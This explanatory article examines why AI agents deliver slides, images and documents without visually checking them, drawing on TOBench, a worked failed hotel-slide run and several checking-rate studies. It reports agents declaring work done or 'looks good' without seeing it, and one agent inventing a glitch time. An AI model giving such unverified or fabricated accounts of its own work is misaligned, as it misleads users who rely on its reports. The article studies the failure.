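# How AI agents fail to check the slides, images and documents they produce

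## Files, rendered pages and what it takes to check one

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it do things on a computer, such as open files, run commands and search the web. People now give agents a good deal of office and design work, such as making slide decks, retouching images, laying out reports and editing videos. The file an agent delivers is called the artifact. Agents often say the artifact is ready without having looked at it, and the person who opens it finds a heading printed across a photograph or a logo half off the page.

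A human designer would rarely make this mistake, because designers look at the page as they work. Agents mostly work without seeing the page, because of how they run and what a slide file contains.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text (and often images), produces text, and stops. To act on a computer, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs the actions it requests, returns the results and controls when the run ends. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for newcomers, summarizes this as agent = model + harness.

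The model and the harness communicate through tool calls. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model ends the run by writing a message to the user instead of another tool call. One of Bolin's sample messages is "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

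This basic loop ends when the model stops calling tools, and nothing in it tests whether the model's closing message is true. A harness can include such a test, and *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 ways of organising the checking.

Tool output is also the model's only source of information about its own work. After a save command, that output is typically one line of text confirming the save. To see the slide, the model has to request a picture, a program has to render it, and the harness has to pass it back as an image. Visual inspection means the model receives the artifact as an image and evaluates it.

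### The file and the picture

An agent usually makes a slide by writing code, whereas a person making one by hand drags a box across the screen and sees where it lands. Anthropic's *PPTX creation, editing, and analysis* is a skill, a package of instructions that an agent loads when a task needs it. It describes a PowerPoint file as a ZIP archive of XML files, which are plain text with tags around it. The skill instructs the agent to make a new deck by writing a script for pptxgenjs, a JavaScript library that produces PowerPoint files. To change an existing deck, the agent unzips the archive, edits the text of the slide's XML file and zips the archive up again.

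An agent writes a slide title as a line of code that sets the text box's distance from the left edge, its width, its words and their size, such as 32 points. There is no picture of the slide until a program such as PowerPoint or LibreOffice reads the file, works out where every letter and shape goes, and draws them. This process is called rendering, and the resulting picture is the render. A person who opens the deck sees the render, not the XML stored in the file.

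A file can be valid and still render incorrectly. The copy of the skill that Tessl hosts warns about one such case. In pptxgenjs, the default slide is 10 inches wide, not 13.3. If an agent plans for the wider format and places a box 11 inches from the left, the library writes that coordinate into the file as given, and in the skill's words "the shape just isn't on the slide". The script raises no error, and the file still contains the box and all its text.

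Text that overflows its box is a more common problem. According to *Text-related objects*, part of the manual for python-pptx, a Python library that writes PowerPoint files, a text frame has a setting for how to resize text that would otherwise run past the shape. But the setting doesn't resize the text itself. How far the text must shrink depends on the widths of the letters in the chosen font and on where the lines break, so an answer to the programmers' question *How to make long text fit into a text frame* leaves the resizing to a rendering engine. Its writer had run into the problem "again and again" and found that only cutting the content by hand until it fitted worked reliably.

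Programs return zero to report success, but an agent that gets a zero knows only that the command ran. *CLI-Anything* (2026), a paper on giving agents command-line access to ordinary software, calls a harness weak if it checks only for that zero, and stronger if it also confirms that the software rendered the project and that the output has the expected structure or visible content.

Rendering takes extra software, too. A common method is to convert the deck to a PDF with LibreOffice and then convert each page to an image. The slide tool that Nous Research documents for its own agent treats these programs as optional. If they are missing, the tool's rendering script reports that it rendered nothing and lists the missing programs, but still exits with code 0, which normally signals success. Even with the programs installed, the agent sees the slide as LibreOffice renders it, while the user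 may well open it in PowerPoint, which can break lines in slightly different places.

### From defect to repair

To fix a visible defect in a deck, such as a caption that covers part of a chart, an agent has to render the final version, look at the render, notice the defect, and change the file in a way that fixes it. Then it has to render and look again, because repairs can go wrong. A version of the slide skill that Mintlify hosts warns that "one fix often creates another problem".

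The steps form a chain, so their probabilities multiply. Taking rendering and looking as one step, the chance that one pass removes the defect is

$$P(\text{removed}) = P(\text{looks}) \times P(\text{notices} \mid \text{looks}) \times P(\text{repairs} \mid \text{notices})$$

The numbers in this table are invented, to show how the product behaves. They are not measurements.

| Invented case | Looks at the final render | Notices the defect | Repairs it | Defect removed |
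|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks half the time | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Nearly always looks | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Always looks | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Nearly always looks, notices more | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Nearly always looks, notices and repairs more | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

An agent that goes from looking at its output half the time to nearly always removes about twice as many defects, but still leaves 59% of them in place. Looking every time would raise the share removed by only about one more percentage point, while getting better at noticing defects when it looks would raise it by twenty.

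How much repeated checking helps depends on why the agent misses defects. If each round independently removed 42% of the remaining defects, two rounds would remove 66% and three would remove 80%. But misses are probably not random. If the model always detects 60% of defects and never detects the other 40%, perhaps because the overlap is too small for it to make out, the first round still removes 42%. The total then rises to about 55% after two rounds and 58% after three, and it never exceeds 60%. Only testing can show which case is closer to the truth, and the answer largely determines what a rule like "always preview before finishing" can achieve.

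### TOBench

The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) finds that agent benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring models, rarely require the agent to judge its own success and decide whether to stop, retry or recover. The survey does not count checks that only the evaluator makes. *TOBench*, a benchmark that Liu, Dong and colleagues published in May 2026, is mainly intended to test the whole cycle in which an agent acts, inspects the result and revises it.

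TOBench has 100 tasks. In 67 of them the agent works in customer service, for example for a hotel, a shop or an insurer, and in the other 33 it creates things such as office documents, advertisements and game assets. Many of the customer service tasks also end in a slide, an image or a document. There are 324 tools in total, but each task gives the agent only the relevant ones, and a run may last at most 100 turns. Liu and colleagues built one set of tools that exports PowerPoint, Excel and Word files as images, specifically so that agents could inspect the layout. Their published standing instructions also tell the agent to verify its output, adding that "merely executing tool calls is insufficient".

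Every task has its own grading script. Some criteria are matters for code, such as file names and worksheet names. For others a vision model judges the rendered output, and a last group concerns the log of tool calls, for instance whether the agent really looked up the weather it reports. The task counts as solved only if every criterion passes. With $e_{i,j}$ equal to 1 when task $i$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, the score for the task is

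$$S_i = \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} e_{i,j}$$

This rule is harsh because a single small error fails the whole task. In one task, the agent had to count the furniture on a sketched wedding floor plan, and Gemini 3 Pro entered 28 chairs in the budget instead of 27. A hypothetical agent that met each of ten independent criteria 90% of the time would solve only about 35% of its tasks. An agent can therefore score low on TOBench even if much of its work is nearly right.

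The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, solved only 41.0% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus tied for second at 32.0%. Humans reached 94.0%, so the tasks are feasible and the criteria mostly fair. On the creation tasks, Qwen3.5-Plus's score fell from 70% on the easy ones to 50% on the medium and 15.38% on the hard. No model did better on the hard creation tasks, where 15.38% means 2 tasks out of 13, and 12 of the 18 models scored zero. With so few tasks, a single success adds almost eight percentage points, so the ranking of models on the hard creation tasks means very little.

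The models are also old by now. All date from early 2026 or before, and the project page, Pi3AI's *TOBench*, lists no later ones. Results on other benchmarks suggest that newer models would do better. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), a model report from September, gives Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash 71.0 on a set of agent tasks involving images, video or audio, against 34.5 for the earlier Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. On *OmniaBench* (2026), a July benchmark of 1,431 tasks for general agents, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 58.54 and GPT-5.6 Sol 57.14. These results don't come from TOBench itself, so its 41.0% is best read as a measure of models in early 2026.

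What has aged better is the paper's classification of failures. Next to errors in calling tools, errors in the parameters, and weaknesses in perception, Liu and colleagues have a category for agents that fail to verify their own work, with three subtypes:

- No Verification, or no check: the agent makes or edits a visual artifact and declares success without any visual inspection.
- Pseudo-Verification, or a pseudo-check: the agent makes only checks that cannot show whether the result looks right, such as confirming that the file exists or reading its dimensions.
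- Incomplete Verification, or incomplete final inspection: the agent inspects early or local steps but not the whole after putting it together. It might view the source images and never the finished slide, as happened in the paper's example of a hotel welcome slide.

All three fail at the looking step, because the model never sees the final render. Failures of noticing come under perception in the scheme, but the boundary between the two categories is blurry. The paper lists overlapping slide elements as a symptom of poor spatial understanding. An agent that places one text box on top of another and never looks at the render has arguably failed in both ways, so whoever sorts the failures has to choose which to record.

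Liu and colleagues plot error counts per model in a heatmap, but neither the text nor the project page gives totals for the three categories. The paper describes the sorting as manual, but the code that Pi3AI published includes a script that sends the logs of failed runs to Gemini 3 Pro, one of the models under test, for analysis. Perhaps people drew up the categories and the model applied them.

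The scores can't replace the missing counts. The paper's examples of tool criteria involve things like searches, maps and weather, not previews, so an agent could presumably pass a task without looking at its output if its first attempt happened to be right. An agent could also check its output carefully and still fail on something else.

Liu and colleagues claim more than this evidence supports when they write that missing visual verification "directly explains" the poor results on hard creation tasks. They read through failed runs and found agents that had not looked at their output. They did not rerun the same tasks with a forced preview to see how many of the failures went away, as other researchers have since done on other tasks. If the agents were also bad at noticing or repairing defects, forcing them to look would have fixed only some of those runs.

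## One failed run, step by step: a hotel welcome slide

Liu and colleagues print one of their failed runs call by call, including the agent's reasoning between calls. The agent had to make a welcome slide for the television in a hotel room. It made 17 tool calls and opened three pictures, but it never looked at the slide. Liu and colleagues don't name the model, and they picked the run to illustrate a failure, so it isn't evidence of how common the failure is. The log does contain enough numbers to work out roughly what the guest would have seen.

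### The task

A simulated user, playing the general manager of the Nebula Heights Resort, wanted to welcome a boy named Leo who was celebrating his tenth birthday and loved space. The agent had a photo of Leo, a hotel logo and a one-slide PowerPoint template. It had to turn the photo into a picture of Leo as an astronaut on the moon, then make a slide with the title "Space Explorer", a birthday greeting, the logo, and the new picture in the position the template specified.

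The agent also had rules that the user didn't mention. The title had to be 32 points and the greeting 24, with the logo at the bottom of the slide, where it shouldn't catch the eye too much. If the astronaut picture didn't match the request, the agent had to generate it again. It also had to review the template before making the slide and follow the template's layout. After finishing, it had to check that the layout was consistent and the design "visually appealing", and fix anything that fell short.

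But one line in the agent's general instructions may have discouraged it from looking at the slide. The line says to inspect images and other media "only when essential for task comprehension or result verification". Looking at a finished slide is result verification, so the line doesn't excuse skipping it, but a model could read it as a reason to look less often.

### What the agent did

The table shows the whole run in order. A "real inspection" means the agent checked the slide visually, and a "missing inspection" means it had reason to look but didn't.

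| Step | What the agent did | What the tools returned | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listed the folder, opened Leo's photo and the logo | Three file names, two pictures | Real inspection of the inputs |
| 2 | Asked for information about the template file | File size, slide count, layout names | Pseudo-check of the template |
| 3 | Generated the astronaut picture and opened it | The picture | Real inspection of one component |
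| 4 | Created a deck from the template and read its shape list | Four shapes, with coordinates | Missing inspection of the template slide |
| 5 | Added the title, greeting, picture and logo | Four confirmations | Missing inspection of the layout |
| 6 | Saved the deck | The file's path | Missing inspection of the finished slide |
| 7 | Extracted the deck's text | "Welcome Title" | Pseudo-check |
| 8 | Read the shape list again | Eight shapes | Pseudo-check |
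| 9 | Listed the folder again | Five file names | Pseudo-check |
| 10 | Declared the task done | A confirmation of the claim | Missing inspection of the finished slide |

The agent handled the pictures well. It used the logo as the user had asked, and recognized it as Hilton's although the hotel in the task has another name. After generating the astronaut picture, it opened the file and found the spacesuit, moon, spaceship and starry sky that the user wanted. If the image generator had left out the spaceship, the agent would have had a fair chance of noticing.

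The agent never looked at the template in this way. The file information listed a size of 34,819 bytes, one slide, and 11 layouts with names like "Title Slide" and "Two Content". The agent then wrote that it had "a clear picture of the template and the images", although it had seen only the images. From then on, it had to use numbers to work out where the astronaut picture belonged in the template.

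Convenience may explain the difference, since the agent can open a PNG with one call but has to render a slide first. The PowerPoint tools in this run come from an open-source package whose public description, PyPI's *Office-PowerPoint-MCP-Server*, lists no tool for rendering a slide. Liu and colleagues' own export tool belongs to a different package. The agent may not have had it here, because each task provides only some of the tools and the log doesn't show which. But the agent never looked for a way to render the slide or mentioned that it lacked one. It also had plenty of turns left under the limit of 100.

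### Where everything landed

The first shape on the template's slide was a placeholder, a box that a template provides for the user to fill. PowerPoint classed this one as a subtitle, but it contained the words "Welcome Title", so "Space Explorer" almost certainly belonged there. The tool gave the placeholder's position in the file's own units, with its top edge at 664,105 and a height of 563,562. The source code of python-pptx counts 914,400 of these units to the inch, which gives

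$$\text{top} = \frac{664{,}105}{914{,}400} \approx 0.73 \text{ in}, \qquad \text{bottom} = \frac{664{,}105 + 563{,}562}{914{,}400} \approx 1.34 \text{ in}$$

The same division puts its left edge at 4.09 inches and its right edge at 8.42.

The agent had planned to set the "Welcome Title" to "Space Explorer". The package has a tool for this, `populate_placeholder`, but the agent instead called the tool that adds a new text box. It placed the box 0.5 inches from the top and made it 9 inches wide, without specifying a left edge or a height.

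The new title overlaps the placeholder for almost any values of the missing numbers. Its box is 9 inches wide, so the two overlap horizontally if the box starts anywhere between the left edge of the page and 8.4 inches. At 72 points to the inch, a line of 32-point type takes up at least 0.44 inches, so the title reaches down to at least 0.94 inches, while the placeholder starts at 0.73. How badly the letters collide depends on fonts and margins that aren't in the log.

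The agent placed the other objects by coordinates too:

| Object | Top edge (in) | Bottom edge (in) | Left to right (in) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder with "Welcome Title" | 0.73 | 1.34 | 4.09 to 8.42 |
| New box with "Space Explorer" | 0.50 | not given | 9 wide |
| New box with the greeting | 2.00 | not given | 9 wide |
| Astronaut picture | 3.00 | 7.00 | 2.50 to 8.50 |
| Logo | 7.50 | 8.30 | 4.50 to 6.50 |
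| Bottom of the page (assumed) | | 7.50 | |

The log doesn't state the slide's size, so the last row is an assumption, though a fairly safe one. When a file doesn't specify a size, PowerPoint assumes 9,144,000 by 6,858,000 units, or 10 by 7.5 inches, according to Microsoft's description of how PowerPoint reads the file format, *2.1.1110 Part 1 Section 19.2.1.39, sldSz (Presentation Slide Size)*. Widescreen slides are wider but also 7.5 inches high, according to pptxgenjs' list of standard sizes, *layout units*. On either format, the top edge of the logo sits exactly on the bottom edge of the slide, so the whole logo is below the slide.

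The other two formats that pptxgenjs lists are only 5.625 and 6.25 inches high, so the logo would be further off the slide and the bottom of the astronaut picture would also be cut off. The logo would be fully visible only on a custom slide at least 8.3 inches high.

The agent worked down the page, starting each object below the previous one, and placed the logo last. There is no sign in the log that it checked the page's height.

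The agent requested the picture in 16:9 format but gave it a frame 6 inches wide and 4 inches high. A 16:9 picture that wide should be 3.375 inches high, so if the tool applied both numbers as given, it stretched Leo vertically by about 19%. The picture and the logo are also off-center on both slide formats. Their midpoint is 5.5 inches from the left edge, while the middle of the slide is at 5 inches on the standard format and 6.67 on the widescreen one.

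### The checks after saving

After saving the deck, the agent wrote that it would verify the final result. It first extracted the text and got only "Welcome Title", the template's sample wording, which it was supposed to have replaced. Extracted text can't show whether a slide looks right, but this text did show that something was wrong. The agent moved on without commenting on it.

The output also contained neither "Space Explorer" nor the greeting. PyPI describes the tool as extracting the text of all slides, and the example output for another tool in the package, which reads a single slide, includes ordinary text boxes, so both texts should presumably have been there. The fault is probably in the tool, because the shape list shows that the boxes existed. The public description may not match the version Liu and colleagues used, which had 37 tools, while the description counts 32 in one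 place and 34 in another. But an agent that believed the output would have concluded that its title and greeting were missing, and would have investigated.

The agent could also have seen from the second shape list that all the template's shapes were still on the slide. The slide had started with four shapes, the agent had added four, and there were now eight. The printed log cuts the list off after the first shape, so the other three template shapes are unknown. They may well be placeholders for the greeting, the picture and the logo, in which case the slide has other leftovers besides the title.

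The list also repeated the placeholder's coordinates, which were enough to reveal the overlap. But the list gave positions in file units, and the agent had placed its boxes in inches. To see the overlap, the agent would have had to recognize that 664,105 file units was less than a quarter of an inch from 0.5 inches.

The agent concluded, "The presentation looks good!", although it had still not seen an image of the presentation. It then listed the folder, which confirmed that a file named welcome_tv.pptx existed but not that the slide had anything on it.

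The agent wrote in its closing summary that it had inserted the logo "at the bottom of the slide" and kept it small so it wouldn't be too eye-catching. It then called the tool that ends the run, which returned the message "you have claimed the task is done!"

### What one look would have shown

A render of the saved slide would have shown two overlapping titles near the top, a slightly elongated boy in a spacesuit, and no logo. Liu and colleagues print the slide's initial and final states, and in the caption they blame the skipped visual check for "layout overlap and formatting errors". The overlap is consistent with the calculation. The caption doesn't mention the logo or the stretched picture, so the only evidence for those two errors is the arithmetic, which for the logo also depends on an assumed page height.

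The caption describes the skipped check as "leading to" the overlap, which is a little imprecise. The agent caused the overlap by adding a text box instead of filling the placeholder. Checking the finished slide could only have caught this mistake after it was made, but looking at the template beforehand might have prevented it.

If the agent had looked at the slide once, it would probably have caught the overprinted title, which is hard to miss, and perhaps the missing logo. A slide without a logo can look complete, so the agent has to compare it with the request to notice the absence. The agent might still have missed the 19% stretch, which is subtle enough that many people would let it through.

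The same figure includes a second failed run, in which the agent had to illustrate a written tutorial with two frames from a screen recording. Here the agent did open both frames before finishing, and it wrote that they looked good. According to the caption, they were the wrong frames, because the agent had failed to match the narration to the video.

The hotel slide would have been easy to repair. The agent could have put "Space Explorer" in the placeholder and deleted the extra box. Placing the logo was harder because the stretched picture ended at 7 inches, leaving only half an inch of page for a logo 0.8 inches high. At its correct height of 3.375 inches, the picture would have ended at 6.375 inches and left 1.125 inches, enough for the logo at the size the agent chose. The agent would then have needed to look at the slide again, at least to check why the template's other three shapes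 were there.

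## Finishing without looking: how often it happens and why

The hotel slide is a single case, so it can't show how often agents finish without looking at their work. Researchers have counted how often agents look in several other settings, and the rates range from almost never to almost always. Much of this variation comes from differences in the tasks and in what each team counted.

### Measured rates

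The widest gap between agents comes from *Solve Vision with Code* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, November 2026), which gave three commercial coding agents the same 500 visual puzzles, for 1,500 runs in total. Each puzzle was a picture with an instruction, such as moving a figure through a grid of numbered cells by a shortest route. The agent had to write a program that drew the answer as a short video. All three agents had the same kind of sandbox, one attempt and 30 minutes per puzzle.

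| Agent and model | Checked its rendered output | Tool calls per puzzle | Input tokens per puzzle | Median time | Score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 94.0% | 9.2 | 233,000 | 105 s | 0.894 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 13.8% | 3.2 | 57,000 | 22 s | 0.923 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | no percentage given | 25.3 | 659,000 | 218 s | 0.893 |

For Gemini CLI, the paper instead reports how often the agent opened the picture containing the puzzle, which was on fewer than 2% of tasks. This figure doesn't measure how often it looked at its answer. The agent mostly worked out what was in the picture by running scripts that read pixel values, about 17 times per puzzle.

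Luo and colleagues also list output checks separately from image views, so some of the checks in the table may have been programmatic. Claude Code, at least, seems to have looked, because 56% of its tool calls late in a run opened images.

Codex checked least and scored highest, which makes sense because the puzzles have flat colors and exact geometry, so a program that computes the right answer will usually draw it correctly too. Slides need more checking, since the agent can't tell from its own code where a line of text will break. A 13.8% checking rate may be sensible for these puzzles but too low for slides.

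In September 2026, Wang, Chi and colleagues had agents rebuild 500 scientific flow diagrams as editable PowerPoint slides for *PPTBench* (2026), and counted how often each agent rendered or inspected its slide. At maximum reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts, GPT-5.6 Sol did this an average of 6.75 times per slide, GPT-5.6 Luna 6.48 times and GPT-5.6 Terra 3.15 times. These averages don't show how often an agent finished a slide without looking at it.

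These are averages, so they could include a fair number of runs with no review, and a render counts even if the model never viewed it. The task also makes looking more likely, because the agent starts with a picture that its slide has to match. Outside such copying tasks, reported rates range from a 15% baseline on GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of professional work, to near-universal viewing on VibeVideoBench, a video benchmark.

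Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-SWE*, applied a stricter test to software with a visible interface, checking whether the agent looked at the relevant behavior again after its last substantial edit. Agents running on recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, had to repair websites, games, mobile apps and server systems. They could take screenshots and click around in the running program. Reviewers applied the test by reading 116 runs in which the agent had screenshots and changed the code.

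| Kind of software | Looked after the last edit | Did not look | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 24 | 7 | 1 |
| Games | 7 | 11 | 13 |
| Server systems | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Mobile apps | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 64 | 38 | 14 |

About a third of the sampled runs ended without a look at the final version, and slightly over half ended with one. The team selected up to two failed runs and one successful run for each combination of model and software type, so these proportions describe the sample rather than all the runs.

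Zhang and colleagues studied ordinary coding work by seven models in October 2026. Only 6.2 to 13.6% of the turns in which an agent edited files were followed by a recognized checking command before the next edit or the end of the run. These are percentages of editing turns, not runs, so an agent that makes ten edits in a row and then runs the tests once has a rate of 10%, even though it tested the finished program. The figure is good evidence that agents edit in long stretches without checking, but it doesn't measure how many of them finished without checking, and it doesn't cover checks of pictures.

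### Agents that can't see, and agents that don't look

Sometimes an agent doesn't look at its output simply because it can't. *MMTB* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark of tasks with audio and video files, used a harness called Terminus-2 that returns only text to the model, even if the model can process images. In other cases the model itself has no vision. Zhang and colleagues gave such models a tool that renders the artifact and returns a written description by another model, Qwen3.7-Plus. The agent then won't learn about a misplaced logo unless the description mentions it.

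Lack of vision can't explain the November results, though. Codex received each puzzle as an image, and in one run it correctly named "the medium-sized circle at the lower right" as the answer before writing any code. On most puzzles, it still submitted its video without checking it. Gemini CLI opened the puzzle picture on 10 of 500 tasks, so it evidently could have done so on the other 490.

TOBench is a useful test case because its designers supplied export tools and told agents to verify their output. The hotel run is weak evidence here because that agent may not have had the export tool.

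But an agent that edits a photo needs no export tool, because it can open the result with the same single call that the hotel agent used on Leo's picture. Liu and colleagues report that agents stopped without inspecting the result, or relied on metadata, in many image editing tasks as well as in slide tasks. The image edits are better evidence than the slides that something besides a missing tool causes these failures.

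In another of their printed runs, GPT-4o had to find the moment in a game recording when a glitch duplicates items. It exported nine frames, opened only the first, and then made up the time of the glitch and the steps to reproduce it. The unopened frames were inputs rather than output, so this isn't strictly a case of an agent failing to check what it produced, but it could have opened any of the other eight with a single call.

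### Messages that report success

After the hotel agent added its title, the tool replied "Added text box to slide 0", and the agent's next thought began "Good, the title is added." The reply was accurate, but it described the operation and not how the slide looked. The agent got a string of such replies before it saved the file. A model that reads one confirmation after another could plausibly come to treat the work as done.

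This is still conjecture, because none of these studies tested it by changing only the wording of the tool replies. The hotel run also contains a counterexample. The image generator returned the reassuring message "Image generated successfully.", and the agent still opened the picture to see if it looked good.

The agent had instructions to check both the picture and the slide, so it more likely treated them differently because the picture was easier to open.

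This explanation also fits poorly with the November study. Claude Code and Codex both ran Python programs in the same sandbox, and presumably saw much the same message when a program finished without an error. Yet one checked on 94% of puzzles and the other on 14%. Success messages might make all agents look less often, but they are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Tokens, turns and time

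Images do cost money. Heo and colleagues ran the same models with the text-only harness and with a version that adds image viewing:

| Model | Cost per task, text only | Cost per task, with images | Tasks solved, text only | Tasks solved, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | $0.101 | $0.233 | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.818 | $1.672 | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.115 | $0.226 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
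| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.772 | $2.061 | 12.4% | 10.5% |

The cost roughly doubled or more, and the number of solved tasks changed by at most two out of 105. An operator might reasonably turn images off to save that money, although the tasks were about sound and video, where still images are of limited help. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could also take in audio and video directly, it solved 22.9% of the tasks at $0.099 each, which is less than the text-only version cost. A text-only agent has to run extra commands to make up for what it can't perceive, and those also cost money.

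Cost is more likely to reduce checking through the people who configure and build the system than by making an agent decide not to look. *PPTBench* set the agents' reasoning effort, and configurations with more effort tended to inspect their slides more. Going from the lowest setting to the highest raised GPT-5.6 Sol's cost from about 23 cents to about $2 per slide. So someone who picks a cheap setting is probably also getting fewer inspections, perhaps without knowing it. The agents also made more edits at higher effort, so this is evidence that a tight budget cuts work in general, not that agents avoid images in particular.

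Designers of slide software also limit visual checks deliberately. *SeaSlides* (2026) orders its checks by rising cost. It reads error messages first, then runs scripts that detect faults such as blank pages and overflow, and reviews the slides visually only once the other checks have passed. This saves money on decks with obvious faults, but a deck that keeps failing the scripts doesn't get a visual review.

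Designers may limit screenshots to avoid misleading the agent, as well as to reduce cost. *ReDeck* (2026) recompiles the deck after every edit but sends the agent a count of layout violations instead of a screenshot, on the grounds that screenshots at this stage "often cause the agent to hallucinate".

The explanation that agents skip looking at their output to save time and tokens fits Codex reasonably well, since it typically wrote its whole program in close to one pass and finished in 22 seconds. It doesn't fit Gemini CLI, which used almost twelve times as many input tokens as Codex but opened hardly any images.

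### Habits and training

A coding agent gets most of its feedback as text, such as error messages, test results and file listings. Perhaps models trained mainly on coding tasks also rely on text in visual work, and query a picture as they would any other file. Gemini CLI's behavior is consistent with this. It had a picture available but used scripts to examine the pixels 17 times.

Coding agents differ in whether they check their work, though, which suggests that coding work doesn't teach them one common habit. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (August 2026), Canedo had six models build the same small web service 15 times each, using the same harness and prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its own demo in every run, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. These tasks had no visual output to inspect, but the result shows that models can differ completely in how often they check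 their own work, even when they run in the same software.

Models also differ in how many screenshots they look at. In failed website repairs, the median run by GPT-5.6 Terra received 2 images and the median run by Claude Opus 5 received 20, according to Wang, Liang and colleagues. Model strength doesn't fully explain how much a model checks. The weaker models checked less in Canedo's results, but GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available, was the one that skipped most of its checks in the November study.

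Differences between models in the same harness have to come from the models, and so, directly or indirectly, from their training. The reward is the most commonly suspected cause. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. If the grader scores only the finished work, inspecting it doesn't by itself raise the score. In *CUA-SWE*, for example, the reward is 1 if the final code passes the tests and stays within the permitted changes, and 0 otherwise, however often the agent inspected its work.

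Such a reward can still teach a model to look, provided that looking leads to better scores. The expected gain from a look is

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{defect}) \times P(\text{removed} \mid \text{looks}) \times P(\text{grader penalizes the defect})$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 30% of drafts have a visible defect, an agent that looks at the draft removes the defect 42% of the time, and the grader penalizes half of such defects. Looking then raises the expected score by about 6 percentage points, which may be enough for training to reinforce it. If the grader reads only the file's structure, it penalizes none of these defects, so looking makes the run longer without raising the score.

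Graders that can't see the rendered output are attractive because they are inexpensive and consistent. *DeepPresenter* (2026), a system for making presentations, automatically scores slide count, aspect ratio and language, and an agent can satisfy all three criteria without seeing the slides. The system also gives its agent a tool that returns rendered slides, and its developers built inspection into the training runs. But training only on automatic scores like these would give a model no incentive to look at its rendered slides.

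This explanation best fits the large differences between models but is also the hardest to confirm. None of these studies had access to the rewards used to train Claude, GPT or Gemini, or trained two copies of a model with different graders to see which one looks at its output more often.

### Newer models

Better models still have this problem. The 13.8% figure is for GPT-6 Astra, a model from the second half of 2026, though how much the model looks varies between settings. In *CUA-SWE*, it received a median of 7.5 images in its successful website repairs and 41 in its successful mobile repairs. Some of those tasks put necessary information only on the screen, and a run counted as a success only if its log showed valid use of the tools, so looking was part of the task. In a different harness, on a puzzle it can solve by calculation, the same model mostly doesn't look.

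When a task calls for looking at the output, agents now seldom skip it altogether. More often, they look at some point but not after their last edit. Of the 116 runs reviewed, only 6 never included a look at the relevant behavior, while 38 had none after the last edit. The gap was widest for mobile apps, where the agent looked after at least one edit in 19 of 21 runs but after the final edit in only 10.

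Even agents that looked at their work at the end often covered only part of what they had changed. Reviewers found gaps in the checking in 82 of 84 failed runs, but also in 36 of 41 successful ones, so a run can succeed despite a gap. With a long deck, the equivalent is viewing only some of the slides. *Raven* (2026), an agent system from September, appears designed for this, because its slide software sends every slide that the agent hasn't inspected to a second reviewer.

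## Why file, metadata and text checks miss visual defects

An agent that never views its final output has usually still checked something. The agent that made the hotel welcome slide ran three checks after saving it, then approved a slide with one title printed over another. Checks on the file are quick and take little compute, and each establishes a fact, but often not one about how the page looks.

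The table lists the usual checks, roughly from weakest to strongest, each with a defect that would survive it.

| Check | What a pass proves | A defect that survives |
|---|---|---|
| The file exists | Something with the right name is in the folder | The file is damaged and won't open |
| The file opens | A program can read the format | Every slide is blank |
| Size and dimensions | The number of bytes, pages or pixels is plausible | The photo shows the wrong person |
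| Metadata | The file names a certain layout, font or image format | The user's computer lacks the font and substitutes a wider one |
| Extracted text | The words are in the file | The words are white on a white background |
| Object coordinates | The frames in the file are on the page and don't overlap | The text runs out of its frame and across the chart below |
| Rendered layout, measured by code | The letters and shapes are on the page and don't overlap once a program has drawn them | An arrow points to the wrong box |
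| Rendered pixels, viewed by a model | The model found nothing wrong with the picture | A total is a typed number instead of a formula |

The order is only approximate, because a stronger check can miss defects that a weaker one catches. For example, extracted text will reveal a misspelled name, but coordinates won't. The defect in the last row isn't visible in any picture.

### Where the lines break

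A PowerPoint file doesn't store where lines of text break. *PPTBench* (Wang et al.) describes a text frame as a container whose contents the rendering program wraps.

A small calculation shows how little it takes to move a line break. A label with $n$ characters of average width $w$ fits on one line of a frame with usable width $W$ if

$$n \times w \le W$$

Suppose a label has 22 characters averaging 9 points in width, so it takes up 198 points and fits in a frame with 200 points of usable width. If the user's computer substitutes a font that is 2% wider, the label needs about 202 points and its last word drops to a second line. The label is now perhaps 20 points taller and may cover whatever is below it. A check on the frame's coordinates gives the same result in both cases because the file hasn't changed.

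### Valid files, wrong slides

*PPTBench*, the benchmark in which agents rebuild flow diagrams as editable slides, shows how wrong a slide can be even when its file is valid. Wang and colleagues screened 1,000 diagrams from published papers by hand and kept 500. Ten models, in 36 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort, produced 18,000 slides. The instructions required every agent to open or parse its deck before submitting it, so the second check in the table was compulsory.

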